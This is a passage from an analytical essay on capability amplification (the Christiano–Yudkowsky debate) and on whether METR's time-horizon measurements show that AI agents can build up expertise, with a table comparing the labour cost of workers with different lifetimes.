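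Christiano's model for this kind of progress was AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Its search looks ahead from a position and finds better moves than its neural network would suggest alone. The network learns to predict the results of the search, which makes the next search stronger. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that this training stays on course because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a different network that plays slightly better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training another network to reach its later conclusions immediately wouldn't get past that point, and without an outside score, nothing would show that progress had stopped.

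Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. Yudkowsky challenged this expectation with his puzzle about Hessian-free optimization, and the question remains unsettled for concepts that hard. Programming may be easier because it is more like Go. A test suite can show that a program has stopped improving even if no worker understands why.

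### Workers who last longer

Ought chose the 15-minute limit for human workers, and AI agents can now do much longer tasks. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts an agent will complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated this horizon at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The technology publication Every reported that an early version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos, exceeded 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

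If workers had lifetimes like these, they could study the subject themselves. In the next table, each hypothetical worker studies for six hours without a guide and then does eight-minute tasks until its lifetime ends or the work runs out.

| Lifetime | Tasks per worker | Workers for 1,000 tasks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | – | – |
| 7 hours | 7 | 143 | 991 |
| 12 hours | 45 | 23 | 271 |
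| 16 hours | 75 | 14 | 217 |
| 40 hours | 255 | 4 | 157 |

Workers with 16 hours each need less labor than the 15-minute workers did with their guide. They also have no first-learner problem, because any of them can learn the subject. But each worker forgets the subject when its 16 hours end, so the next one studies for another six hours. As the number of tasks grows, their labor approaches 1.6 times the expert's, only slightly less than the 1.625 times for 15-minute workers with a guide.

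However, a time horizon can't simply replace T in such a table, because it measures a task's difficulty in human hours, not how long the model works. According to METR's FAQ, which Every quotes, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours, which is less than the six hours of study in the example.

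The estimates are also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

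Each extra hour of an AI system's time horizon also does not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost no harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On such tasks, an AI worker limited to 15-minute pieces may have little advantage over one that gets 30-minute pieces.

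The more serious problem for accumulated expertise is that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a task at work often depends on other tasks and on colleagues. Using figures from OpenAI and Google about their own internal work, Naam estimates that AI reaches 80 percent success there only on much shorter tasks, about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

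Missing local knowledge could explain part of this difference. By METR's rough ratios of contractor time to maintainer time, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes might take an outsider between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam thinks the difference is too large for this explanation. He calculates that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

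METR has since changed its tests. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

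Both tasks require judgment that people usually develop through years of practice, so the results fit the objection about expertise, but they don't establish that a lack of practice was the cause. Newsroom America mentions another possible reason, that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics.

Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't show whether an agent retains what it learns. METR calculates the horizon from over a hundred diverse software tasks, and an agent can do well on all of them while forgetting each one before starting the next. In the cost model, a longer horizon raises T, while retained learning means a worker incurs C only once. Measuring retention would require giving an agent a series of tasks in one unfamiliar codebase and checking whether it finishes the tenth faster than a similar task at the start.

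An agent that lasts for 16 hours and then forgets everything could spend its last hour writing a guide for its successor. The successor would have to read the guide, and anyone checking the agent's work would have up to 16 hours of it to follow rather than 15 minutes.
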